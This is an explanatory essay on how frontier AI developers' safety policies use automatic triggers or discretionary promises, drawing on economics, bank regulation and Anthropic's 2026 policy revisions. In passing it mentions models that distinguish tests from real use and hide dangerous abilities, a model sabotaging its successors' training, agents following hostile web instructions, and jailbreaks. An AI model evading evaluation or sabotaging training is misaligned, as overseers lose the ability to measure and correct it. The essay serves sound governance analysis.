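# Automatic Triggers versus Discretionary Promises in AI Safety Commitments

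## What a safety commitment consists of and where discretion enters

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents on what they will do if one of their models becomes dangerous. Some of the commitments in these documents are automatic triggers, such as "if X is measured, Y stops", which fix the measurement and the action in advance so that nobody decides afresh whether to act. Others are discretionary promises, such as "before X is reached, we will develop suitable safeguards", which leave the timing, content or strength of the action to the company. The difference matters most when a company has a finished model to sell and rivals close behind, because it then has the most to lose by acting on the commitment.

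Automatic triggers can be hard to tell apart from discretionary promises, because a commitment can be worded as a trigger and still leave the company free to do nearly anything.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system such as a chatbot. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model when more advanced ones appear.

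A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protection. The usual thresholds concern help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers use thresholds because they are based on what a model could do or help someone do, so a model can cross one before anyone is harmed.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into containment measures, deployment measures and assurance processes. Containment measures are security measures, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Deployment measures include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Assurance processes, the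 least developed of the three, provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm.

A safety policy is the published document that combines these elements. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first such policy appeared in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one. The evaluation nonprofit METR compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained provisions for updating the policy.

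### The six parts

Many of these commitments are if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not ready. (Karnofsky helped to develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president.) Anyone carrying out such a commitment would need to settle more than what X and Y are.

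American land managers faced the same difficulty earlier. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, studied triggers that federal agencies had written into plans for forests, wildlife, and oil and gas drilling. These triggers were pre-negotiated commitments to take a specified action if monitoring showed a specified result. Critics of the plans asked who sets the trigger point, who monitors the results, exactly what action the trigger requires, and how the commitment is enforced.

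Those questions carry over to AI, with two more for how a restriction ends and how the rule itself changes. Leaving enforcement aside for the moment, they divide a commitment into six parts:

- The measure is the test or observation.
- The threshold is the result that counts.
- The determination is the formal decision that a model has or has not crossed the threshold.
- The response is what the company must then do.
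- The release condition is what the company must show before a pause or restriction ends.
- The rule for amendment settles who may rewrite the commitment, and when.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield publishes this commitment: "If testing shows that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, we will not release it until adequate safeguards are in place." It looks like an automatic trigger. Larkfield finishes a new model in March, and its managers are eager to sell it in April.

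Larkfield first chooses a test. In the most expensive tests Karnofsky described, researchers recruit people without relevant training, give some of them the model, and set them laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps of weapon-making but use a harmless organism. In the cheapest, the model answers written questions about biology. Most tests in 2024 were of the cheap kind. Written questions are easier than the real task, so a low score is fair evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but a high score leaves it unclear whether the model has reached it. Larkfield can therefore get a high score on the written test and still truthfully state that testing has not shown that anyone could make a pathogen.

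How hard testers try matters as well as which test they choose. A model that seems harmless under one set of prompts may perform much better with other prompts, further training or extra tools, and Larkfield has not committed to any level of testing effort. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Even without bad faith, a busy team at Larkfield with a launch date could fail to test adequately.

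Someone must also decide where to set the threshold, such as whether a model "guides" an untrained person if one attempt in ten succeeds or only if half do. Karnofsky's worked example required a "substantial chance" of success, which a footnote suggested could mean more than 10 percent. Few published policies are even that specific. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve on whether their thresholds were quantitative, eight received 10 percent or less of the available marks. Schultz and Nie considered where to set the threshold the most difficult question about triggers, even though they were writing about wildlife and rangeland, which people had been counting and surveying for a long time.

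A threshold can also change without anyone amending it. Had Larkfield written "can guide an untrained person better than rival models can", each careless release by a rival would have raised the threshold. This wording is close to a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards, or not pause, because of what rivals do. Competitor clauses can appear in the threshold, the response or the rule for amendment, so a reader needs to check all three.

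Suppose that Larkfield's testers conclude that the model has crossed the line. The phrase "testing shows" does not specify who declares the result, but someone has to. Under OpenAI's policy of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, which the chief executive or a delegate could approve or reject, as Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The chief executive could also decide without the group, though the board could reverse the decision. Coggins and colleagues go further and conclude that the policy demanded no safety measure at all, partly on the ground that it was only a PDF file. No voluntary policy could meet that standard. Their narrower finding about who decides does not depend on this conclusion, because it comes directly from OpenAI's text.

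The determination also involves a burden of proof. Larkfield promises to hold a model back if testing shows danger. It could instead have promised to hold a model back unless testing rules danger out, and with tests this imperfect the two rules would often lead to opposite decisions. Developers can also use their discretion here to be more cautious. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

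The response, "we will not release it", covers less than it seems to. It does not stop Larkfield's own staff from using the model, or the company from training a more powerful successor or storing the weights on a server that a competent thief could reach. A trial with two hundred chosen customers may or may not count as release. Under Karnofsky's example, which was stricter on storage, a developer unable to secure such a model should not even keep it.

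The response also contains a deferred mitigation, a safeguard that a policy promises for a future threshold without yet specifying it. Here it is "adequate safeguards," which could mean almost anything. Stelling and colleagues found that real developers often commit to developing mitigations in the same way, and that they were vaguer about misuse than about theft. The highest score for any company's containment measures was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for deployment measures. This is likely because developers can borrow established protocols from cybersecurity but have none for preventing misuse. Some of the vagueness therefore comes from ignorance rather than evasion, but an outsider reading the policy cannot tell which.

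By the second week of April, Larkfield has trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens and added a filter. A measurable release condition might cap the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but none of the twelve companies had set such a figure. A company could also hire a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards and passes them only if the attack fails. The severity of this test depends on how long the team works, how much access it has and who picked it. Larkfield has committed to none of this. Its commitment requires only "adequate" safeguards, so it can end a pause the day after the pause begins.

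Managers can also change the commitment itself. Larkfield published no rule for amendment, so it can issue a new version on the morning of the launch. Companies need some freedom to revise. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and mitigations of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. But a company might make the same edit because it has learned something or because it wants to weaken its commitment. When Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind policies, they found several places where looser wording had replaced firmer wording without a clear justification. They added that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text. Still, the rule for amendment governs the other five parts of the commitment, so even a precise threshold does little to constrain a company that can delete it when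 it becomes inconvenient.

Larkfield starts selling its model in April without having violated its policy. Closing the policy's gaps would take wording more like that in the right-hand column below. The company and all the figures are fictional.

| Part | What Larkfield wrote | What would fix it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "testing" | An outside laboratory runs a named trial with untrained participants before every release and every three months afterwards |
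| Threshold | "can guide an untrained person" | At least 10 percent of participants with the model finish the task, and at least twice as many as in a group with only a search engine |
| Determination | "shows" | The laboratory's finding is final, and an inconclusive result counts as a crossing |
| Response | "we will not release it" | Within 24 hours the company ends all outside access and all internal use except safety testing, and stops training any stronger model |
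| Release condition | "adequate safeguards" | A red team chosen by the laboratory works for 500 hours and obtains no usable instructions |
| Rule for amendment | none | Changes need six months' public notice and never apply to a model already in testing |

The right-hand column has drawbacks too. The trial might measure the wrong thing, or 10 percent might be the wrong number, and Larkfield would then have bound itself to a mistake. A policy can also fix some parts and leave others open, so "automatic" applies to each part separately and only loosely to the whole policy.

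The same division applies to the other kind of commitment. "Before a model reaches this level, we will develop suitable safeguards" has a threshold, but the company must fulfill the promise before any test shows that a model has crossed it. Unless the company also commits to a warning level below the threshold, outsiders can't learn that the safeguards are late until a model has reached the threshold. The word "suitable" also has to define both the response and the release condition.

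### The comparison with banks

Bank regulators have long faced the same choice between fixed rules and judgment, and bank owners have incentives similar to those of AI developers. If risky loans pay off, the owners keep the profit. If the loans fail, the owners lose their stake, but much of the remaining loss falls on depositors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers. The owners of a weak bank therefore have reason to keep taking risks that others would want them to stop taking. Supervisors monitor this danger mainly through the bank's capital, the value of what it owns minus what it owes, which can look healthy for as long as the bank avoids admitting that its loans have gone bad. An AI developer likewise gains from releasing a model, while the victims of a pathogen made with its help would mostly be people who had never dealt with the company. The developer's tests, like measures of bank capital,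 are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues cite the argument that developers' incentives are not well aligned with thorough risk management. The United States has tried both approaches with banks and similar lenders. Regulators used their discretion leniently in the 1980s, and a 1991 law then tied mandatory restrictions to capital.

The main limit of the comparison with banks is who controls the triggers. A statute imposes triggers on banks and a regulator applies them, whereas AI companies write and apply most of their triggers themselves and can amend them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the developers still write the thresholds.

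Bank capital is also easier to measure consistently than AI capability. A capital ratio depends on estimates of what loans are worth, which can be badly wrong, but two examiners who accept the same accounts will calculate the same ratio. Capability is judged from tests, and two competent teams can test the same model and disagree. If fixed triggers turn out to have worked for banks, that would be decent evidence for taking the choice of response away from the firm, but weaker evidence that anyone can put a capability threshold in the right place.

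A bank can end its restrictions by raising new capital, which lifts the same ratio whose fall triggered them. An AI developer has to add safeguards instead, because a model ordinarily keeps its abilities. Somebody has to measure those safeguards separately, and the twelve companies had set no figures for that measurement.

A bank reaches its threshold by losing money, whereas a developer reaches one by building something unusually capable, quite possibly its most valuable product ever. It is not obvious which would find it harder to stop. Bank supervisors have also had many failures to learn from when deciding where to set thresholds. Stelling and colleagues observe that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices through accidents, but that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from them.

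## The case for automatic triggers

A company that promises in March to hold back a dangerous model may well be sincere. By April the model is finished, the company has already received most of the benefit of the promise, and only the burden of keeping it remains. Supporters of automatic triggers want the company to make the decision in March so that it has nothing left to reconsider once the model is finished.

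### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best for someone when they announce it is no longer best for them when they have to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and the research that followed from it helped earn them a Nobel Prize in 2004 (Money and Banking, *Time Consistency*, 2018).

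One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off without houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, nobody would live on the plain. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, and people can predict that the government will do it. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers build the levees. Each decision is sensible at the time, but the result is worse than if a law had banned the houses at the start.

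People act on what they expect, so a later policy affects earlier behavior. A policymaker who decides afresh each time treats earlier behavior as fixed, because by then it is, and so ignores the effect of the later policy on that behavior and the effect of that behavior on welfare. Kydland and Prescott showed that choosing the best action at each moment gives the best overall result only when the product of these two effects is zero.

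The argument for rules doesn't assume bad motives. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes, where nobody's interests conflict.

If an AI developer's staff and investors expect that it will never hold a model back, their decisions can make a pause harder. The safety team has trouble getting money to build safeguards a year ahead, and the sales team signs contracts with a fixed launch date. When a model then crosses a threshold, the safeguards are missing, delay is very expensive, and releasing the model anyway looks reasonable. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven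 months to August 2026, and argues that capital on this scale is a bet on speed. Investors who believed an automatic trigger would be enforced would have to allow for a pause before committing their money.

### A worked example

The developer's position is harder than the government's in one respect, because its interests also conflict with everyone else's. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new model without new safeguards has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Pausing to build the safeguards removes the danger but causes a loss of 40. Continuing without them has an expected loss of 100, so society should want the pause.

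The company would bear the full loss of 40 from pausing but only 20 percent of any harm from continuing, since most of the victims would be strangers. It expects to lose 20 by continuing and 40 by pausing, so it continues. A rule set in advance that made it pause would save society 60.

With these figures, society gains from a pause whenever the chance of danger is above 4 percent, but the company gains only when it is above 20 percent. Between those thresholds, a company that follows its own interests continues when it should pause, even if it estimates the risk honestly. Better testing would not fix this, because a more precise estimate in that range would only confirm that the company benefits from continuing.

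A company can benefit from accepting an automatic trigger before it knows whether it will face the choice the rule governs. Suppose the chance is one in four, and the rule would then leave the company 20 units worse off, an average loss of 5. If a believable promise is worth 8 to the company, through customers' trust, easier recruitment and less pressure from legislators, it gains 3 on average by binding itself. Once the dangerous model arrives, however, the company already has the 8 and can save 20 by breaking a discretionary promise. Customers and legislators who expect this will not give it the 8 for such a promise, so a company that cannot bind itself misses out on the average gain of 3.

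Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a related effect in a formal model. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for all of its own safety work but receives only part of the resulting revenue, so both do less than would maximize their joint profit. In the simplest version, with revenue split evenly, each does half that amount. A well-chosen legal minimum on both companies can leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. But a weak minimum on the adapter alone can make the product less safe, because the builder cuts its own safety work and leaves the adapter to reach the minimum.

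In this model, though, safety raises revenue. Harm to strangers, the main problem in the worked example, does not affect the companies' profits. Companies in the model therefore have a reason to welcome some binding rules, but probably not the expensive ones.

### Why supervisors delay

An outside regulator earns nothing from a release but may still have personal reasons to delay, as bank supervisors did. A supervisor who closes a failing bank invites the question of why nobody acted earlier. If the supervisor waits, the bank may recover, and if it doesn't, someone else may hold the job by then.

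Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, used legislative hearings and sworn depositions to show this happening in Ohio and Maryland, where two deposit-insurance funds collapsed in 1985. In 1980, Ohio's examiners discovered that Home State Savings Bank was dangerously exposed to a single securities firm. The losses were still small, and the examiners recommended strong, immediate action. Successive heads of the state agency instead chose forbearance, which means not enforcing a rule against a weak institution in the hope that it recovers. They negotiated agreements that the bank ignored, and they kept approving its new branches. The bank eventually lost $145 million on the securities firm, more than enough to bring down the insurance fund.

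The examiners already had the information they needed, so better information would not have saved Home State. Kane argues that senior officials served short terms and hoped to leave for better jobs with clean reputations, so they benefited from hiding losses that taxpayers paid for. In the same decade, federal regulators of savings and loan institutions defended forbearance as a way to help weak lenders recover. But Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, argue that the lenient accounting behind it protected top officials' careers.

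Boot and Thakor modeled this reputation problem in 1993 and returned to it in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014). In their model, the regulator cares about both the public interest and looking like a capable monitor. Because closing a bank suggests that the monitoring failed, the regulator closes banks later than would be best for society. Because banks expect this leniency, they take more risk from the start.

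Evidence from American banks also suggests that a supervisor's incentives matter. The law rotates federal and state supervisors through the same banks at fixed intervals, so differences between the banks cannot easily explain differences in how the two groups rate them. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal supervisors downgraded ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This supports the view that outcomes depend on who decides. It is also a warning to supporters of triggers, because both groups were applying identical rules, and a written rule is not automatic if someone still has to judge whether its conditions hold.

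At an AI company, the executives who would declare that a model has crossed a threshold may also have approved its training, set the budget for safeguards and chosen the launch date. If the safeguards are not ready, declaring a crossing means admitting that they are late. With an automatic trigger, no one has to volunteer that admission. The trigger also protects cautious managers, who can tell colleagues that they had no choice under the rule.

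### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Karnofsky's 2024 argument for if-then commitments starts from a disagreement. Some people thought that AI might soon be able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, while others thought this was very far off or would never happen. Both groups could still agree on what should follow if the ability appeared. People who thought the danger was near could expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon, and those who thought it was remote could expect it to require little more than testing.

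In the worked example, a skeptic who sees only a 2 percent chance that the dangerous case will ever arise still expects the rule to save 1.2 on average, which is 2 percent of 60. Signing makes sense if the testing costs less than that. Asking early, before anyone knows whose product the rule will delay, probably also helps.

Karnofsky's second argument was that commitments lead companies to build safeguards before they are needed. A company that expects a dangerous ability by a certain date can work out what staff and security it will need by then. Karnofsky cited Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of safeguards in time. A company's account of itself is fairly weak evidence, but this is the kind of early preparation to be expected if the flood-plain argument is right. A trigger could also do much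 of its good without ever firing if it led to the "race to the top" that Karnofsky hoped for, in which developers would compete on safeguards because they could not release powerful models without them.

The third argument was that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for law. Companies would learn which tests and safeguards were practical, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could then make the proven parts compulsory, perhaps in as little as two years. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

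This forecast was quite good. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) counts eleven companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. However, California's law requires the policy document but does not set the triggers in it.

Karnofsky also allowed for an "escape clause", which would let a developer abandon its commitments if another developer not following them came close to building more capable models. The worry was that rules binding only responsible developers would let irresponsible ones take the lead. That worry is serious, but the clause releases a company just when competition makes it most tempting to abandon its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Karnofsky later supported Anthropic's decision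 to abandon many of its specific commitments.

### What outsiders and rivals can rely on

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple and easily understood, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. OpenAI's charter has no such rule. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, but the charter says only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) remarks that there is little point in worrying about whether OpenAI will change its criteria, because it has not set any. An outsider would therefore find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken this promise. If a policy instead required outside access to end within 24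 hours of a failed test, a journalist could check compliance with only the test result and the time that access ended.

Companies' past conduct gives outsiders reason to check whether they keep their commitments. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Strong security is probably much more expensive than watermarking, so these results roughly fit the view that companies keep the promises that cost them least.

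Rivals also need to be able to check whether a company is keeping its commitment. A company might willingly pause if it knew the others would do the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that choose how fast to develop AI and concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down together would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

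*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) works out when two firms could sustain such a pact if each responds to the other's cheating by racing. If the risk of disaster is low enough, no pact holds, and if it is high enough, the pact holds however long cheating goes unnoticed. In between, whether the pact holds depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose both firms agree to work at half speed, but one secretly works at full speed for six months before its rival finds out. The cheating firm then has a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

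Automatic triggers would help most in this middle range. If a rule specifies the test and the deadline for acting, rivals can spot a breach soon after the deadline passes. A company that has promised only "suitable" safeguards can say for months that it is still deciding what is suitable.

A mutual auditor could give rivals this assurance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* describes it as an outside body that tests every participating developer's models. Each developer would pause certain work if any participant's model failed, so no company would have to stop alone. But competitors who agree to stop work together may be restricting output in a way that American antitrust law forbids. A pause required by law would not raise this problem, so rivals may need legislation before they can safely rely on each other.

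### What the argument assumes

The case for triggers depends on having a measure that responds to the danger before the harm occurs, though it need not be very accurate. In the worked example, a pause causes a loss of 40 and prevents an expected loss of 100 when the alarm is right. If a false alarm prevents nothing, the rule is still worthwhile as long as more than 40% of alarms are right. Missed dangers are harder to tolerate, because a trigger that fails to fire prevents no loss and may reassure people who should be worried. Critics doubt that current capability tests are reliable enough.

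Breaking or rewriting the rule must also have serious consequences for the company. The company in the example gains 20 by continuing, so the rule binds it only if it would lose more than 20 in fines, trust or staff by abandoning the rule. A company loses no trust over a change that nobody notices, and *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure the changes that developers do not disclose. Its coders record what result counts as crossing a threshold separately from what action that result requires, because weakening the required action can make a policy ineffective even when the threshold looks unchanged.

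Kydland and Prescott suggested that a legislature could set economic rules that took effect only after a two-year delay, and that rules should be slow to change except in emergencies. The emergency exception would cause trouble for AI, because a company that has fallen behind a rival is likely to call that an emergency. Two years is also a long time to keep a badly chosen threshold when the technology moves this fast.

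*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that sincerely wants to maintain safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement. However, government rules do not always last. A 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the American government. President Trump ended that requirement by rescinding the order, though a statute would have been harder to remove.

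If breaking a rule has serious consequences, a company may instead look for a reading of the test results under which the rule does not apply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) discusses work by Schuett, who observes that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially, and who recommends internal auditors to check compliance. Because these auditors still work for the company, a trigger is likely to constrain the company more when someone outside it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

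## The case for judgment and for safeguards specified later

An automatic trigger helps only if someone can write a good one before the danger appears. Anthropic tried for more than two years, then in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause if required safeguards were missing and explained why in an announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, had by then joined the company and led the rewrite of the policy. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the change by arguing that binding commitments are harder to get right than they had seemed and that a bad one can make it harder to do the right thing later.

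Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in reaching this conclusion. But the researchers at GovAI, who at first reacted rather negatively to the change, came to agree with most of the justification.

### Safeguards for abilities nobody has seen

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone. The company had described the safeguards for the nearest capability levels in detail but deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models.

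If the company had specified its safeguards in 2023, with a chatbot in mind, it would probably have required training the model to refuse dangerous questions and filtering what users type. Neither helps much when a model working unattended picks up hostile instructions from a web page. The company could have met every requirement and still been unprotected, and its safety staff would have spent their time on the wrong safeguards.

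Older industries have records to work from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that nuclear engineers often base their estimates on past rates of component failure, whereas AI developers' estimates are mostly qualitative. When developers do give numbers, these often come from asking experts. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.)

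Karnofsky still favors specific lists of safeguards where people understand what belongs on them, as they do to some extent for chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources. For more capable models, Karnofsky would prefer something like drug approval, in which the developer must show that the risk is low but can choose its safeguards and how to make the case. Anthropic recommends such a regime for the whole industry but has not bound itself to it.

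Economists study the same difficulty as the problem of incomplete contracts. A factory that signs a ten-year deal with a supplier cannot specify parts for machines that nobody has designed yet. If the contract fixes the parts today, both sides may be stuck with obsolete ones. So the contract leaves gaps, and it matters who has the right to decide how to fill them. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics partly for working out the consequences. One is that whoever holds this right can use it at the other side's expense, so the other side will expect this and invest less in the relationship.

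The theory therefore supports leaving future safeguards open, but not necessarily letting the company choose them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, but points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. A similar body for AI could judge which safeguards are needed without having a model to sell, but no such body exists yet.

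### Thresholds that describe the wrong danger

A commitment can also direct effort to the wrong place. Anthropic's policy emphasized the theft of model weights, so its security staff concentrated on a few measures against theft, mainly a limit on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which slows the copying of a file as large as a model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company underinvested in many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also could not agree on whether the standard required them to stop a skilled employee with authorized access.

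The list of dangers changes too. The February 2026 policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added sabotage, the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could manipulate how its successors are trained or used. By October the company was considering another danger, the speed of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that policies against releasing dangerous models might need an added element to address it. A trigger that blocks the release of one model does little to slow research that is moving too fast everywhere.

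The Frontier Model Forum worries about static standards, which fix the acceptable level of risk at some date, such as 2023, and never adjust it. Such standards are clear and consistent, but threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratories that sell DNA became much better at screening their customers, the same advice from a model would be less dangerous, and the old threshold would be too strict. If laboratory equipment became cheaper, the old threshold might be too lax.

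Developers can instead ask how much risk a model adds to what other tools already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model may add too little risk to matter while the total keeps growing. A flexible baseline can therefore fail as badly as a fixed one, and the failure is harder to notice. Twenty releases that each raise the risk by 2 percent would together raise it by almost half, but no single release would look like the one to stop.

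Even when a threshold addresses the right danger, it may be unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

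Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone". Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that they were unnecessary. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine that a company would cross a single threshold early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments to act.

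This is a serious problem for a rule that requires proof of danger. It is less serious for one that applies once a company can no longer show safety, because that rule takes effect at the start of the grey zone. Anthropic acted at that point and says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so a false alarm would have been tolerable. A rule that required the company to stop for years on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

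### Pausing alone

The best-known argument for the change was about competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to remarks quoted by Futurism. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and would then have less influence over the technology and fewer advanced models for safety research.

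The worked example from the case for triggers shows when this matters. In that example, a pause that cost 40 prevented an expected loss of 100, assuming nobody else would cause the same harm. If there is a 50 percent chance that a rival would cause it anyway, the pause prevents an expected loss of 50, which is still more than its cost. Above 60 percent, the pause costs more than it saves. That threshold would be lower if pausing created extra danger by putting a careless rival in the lead.

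A lone pause could still be worthwhile if it warned governments, but Karnofsky doubts that it would do so in the grey zone. Without convincing evidence, the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose that everyone stop, since a company that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to want that.

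Karnofsky rejects the common comparison between the AI race and a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A lone pause might still be right one day, but that would depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence persuasive, and he has little confidence that anyone can write those conditions down in advance.

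In June 2026, the two leading American developers argued for different approaches. Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause at once, with checks on compliance, according to a summary by Fudan University. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the tools needed for a joint slowdown were missing. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which laboratory employees said the world lacked the technical and governance means to control the pace of the whole frontier.

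Some critics think restraint should begin before everyone agrees to it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the effort is serious before negotiating an international slowdown. This argument fits a country better than a single company, but in both cases it depends on whether one party's restraint makes others more likely to follow.

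On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive, not a response to a security incident. The delay was for at least six weeks, and Anthropic could extend it if unsatisfied with its progress on safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

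This is decent evidence that managers can use discretion to be cautious. It also weakens the claim that slowing down alone would hurt a company too much, but only slightly, because six weeks is far shorter than the multi-year pauses that worried Karnofsky, and one morning's share price is little evidence of how much losing a lead would hurt. The company also chose the delay itself and will decide when to end it.

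In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but makes a discretionary promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei also announces something closer to an automatic rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, to apply across the industry.

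The competition argument is against binding one company while its rivals stay free, so it is consistent with a longer wait for everyone. Gallagher makes this point against Anthropic, writing that its old policy failed because the requirements applied only to Anthropic, and that the requirements were not wrong.

### Requirements that nobody can meet

Karnofsky disagrees about the requirements. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached the next capability levels. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. But a report by the research organization RAND described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to comply in time except by pausing, potentially for years,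 or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

The requirement affected how people judged the evidence. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed the line would have severely damaged the company, with little apparent benefit to the public. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

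This could happen without dishonesty. When test results are ambiguous, a tester can nearly always defend answering "probably not yet". If "yes" shuts down the company and "probably not yet" changes nothing, even conscientious people will look harder for flaws in the evidence of danger. Once they have read one requirement generously, they have a precedent for reading the next one the same way. A more severe response can therefore make the determination less reliable.

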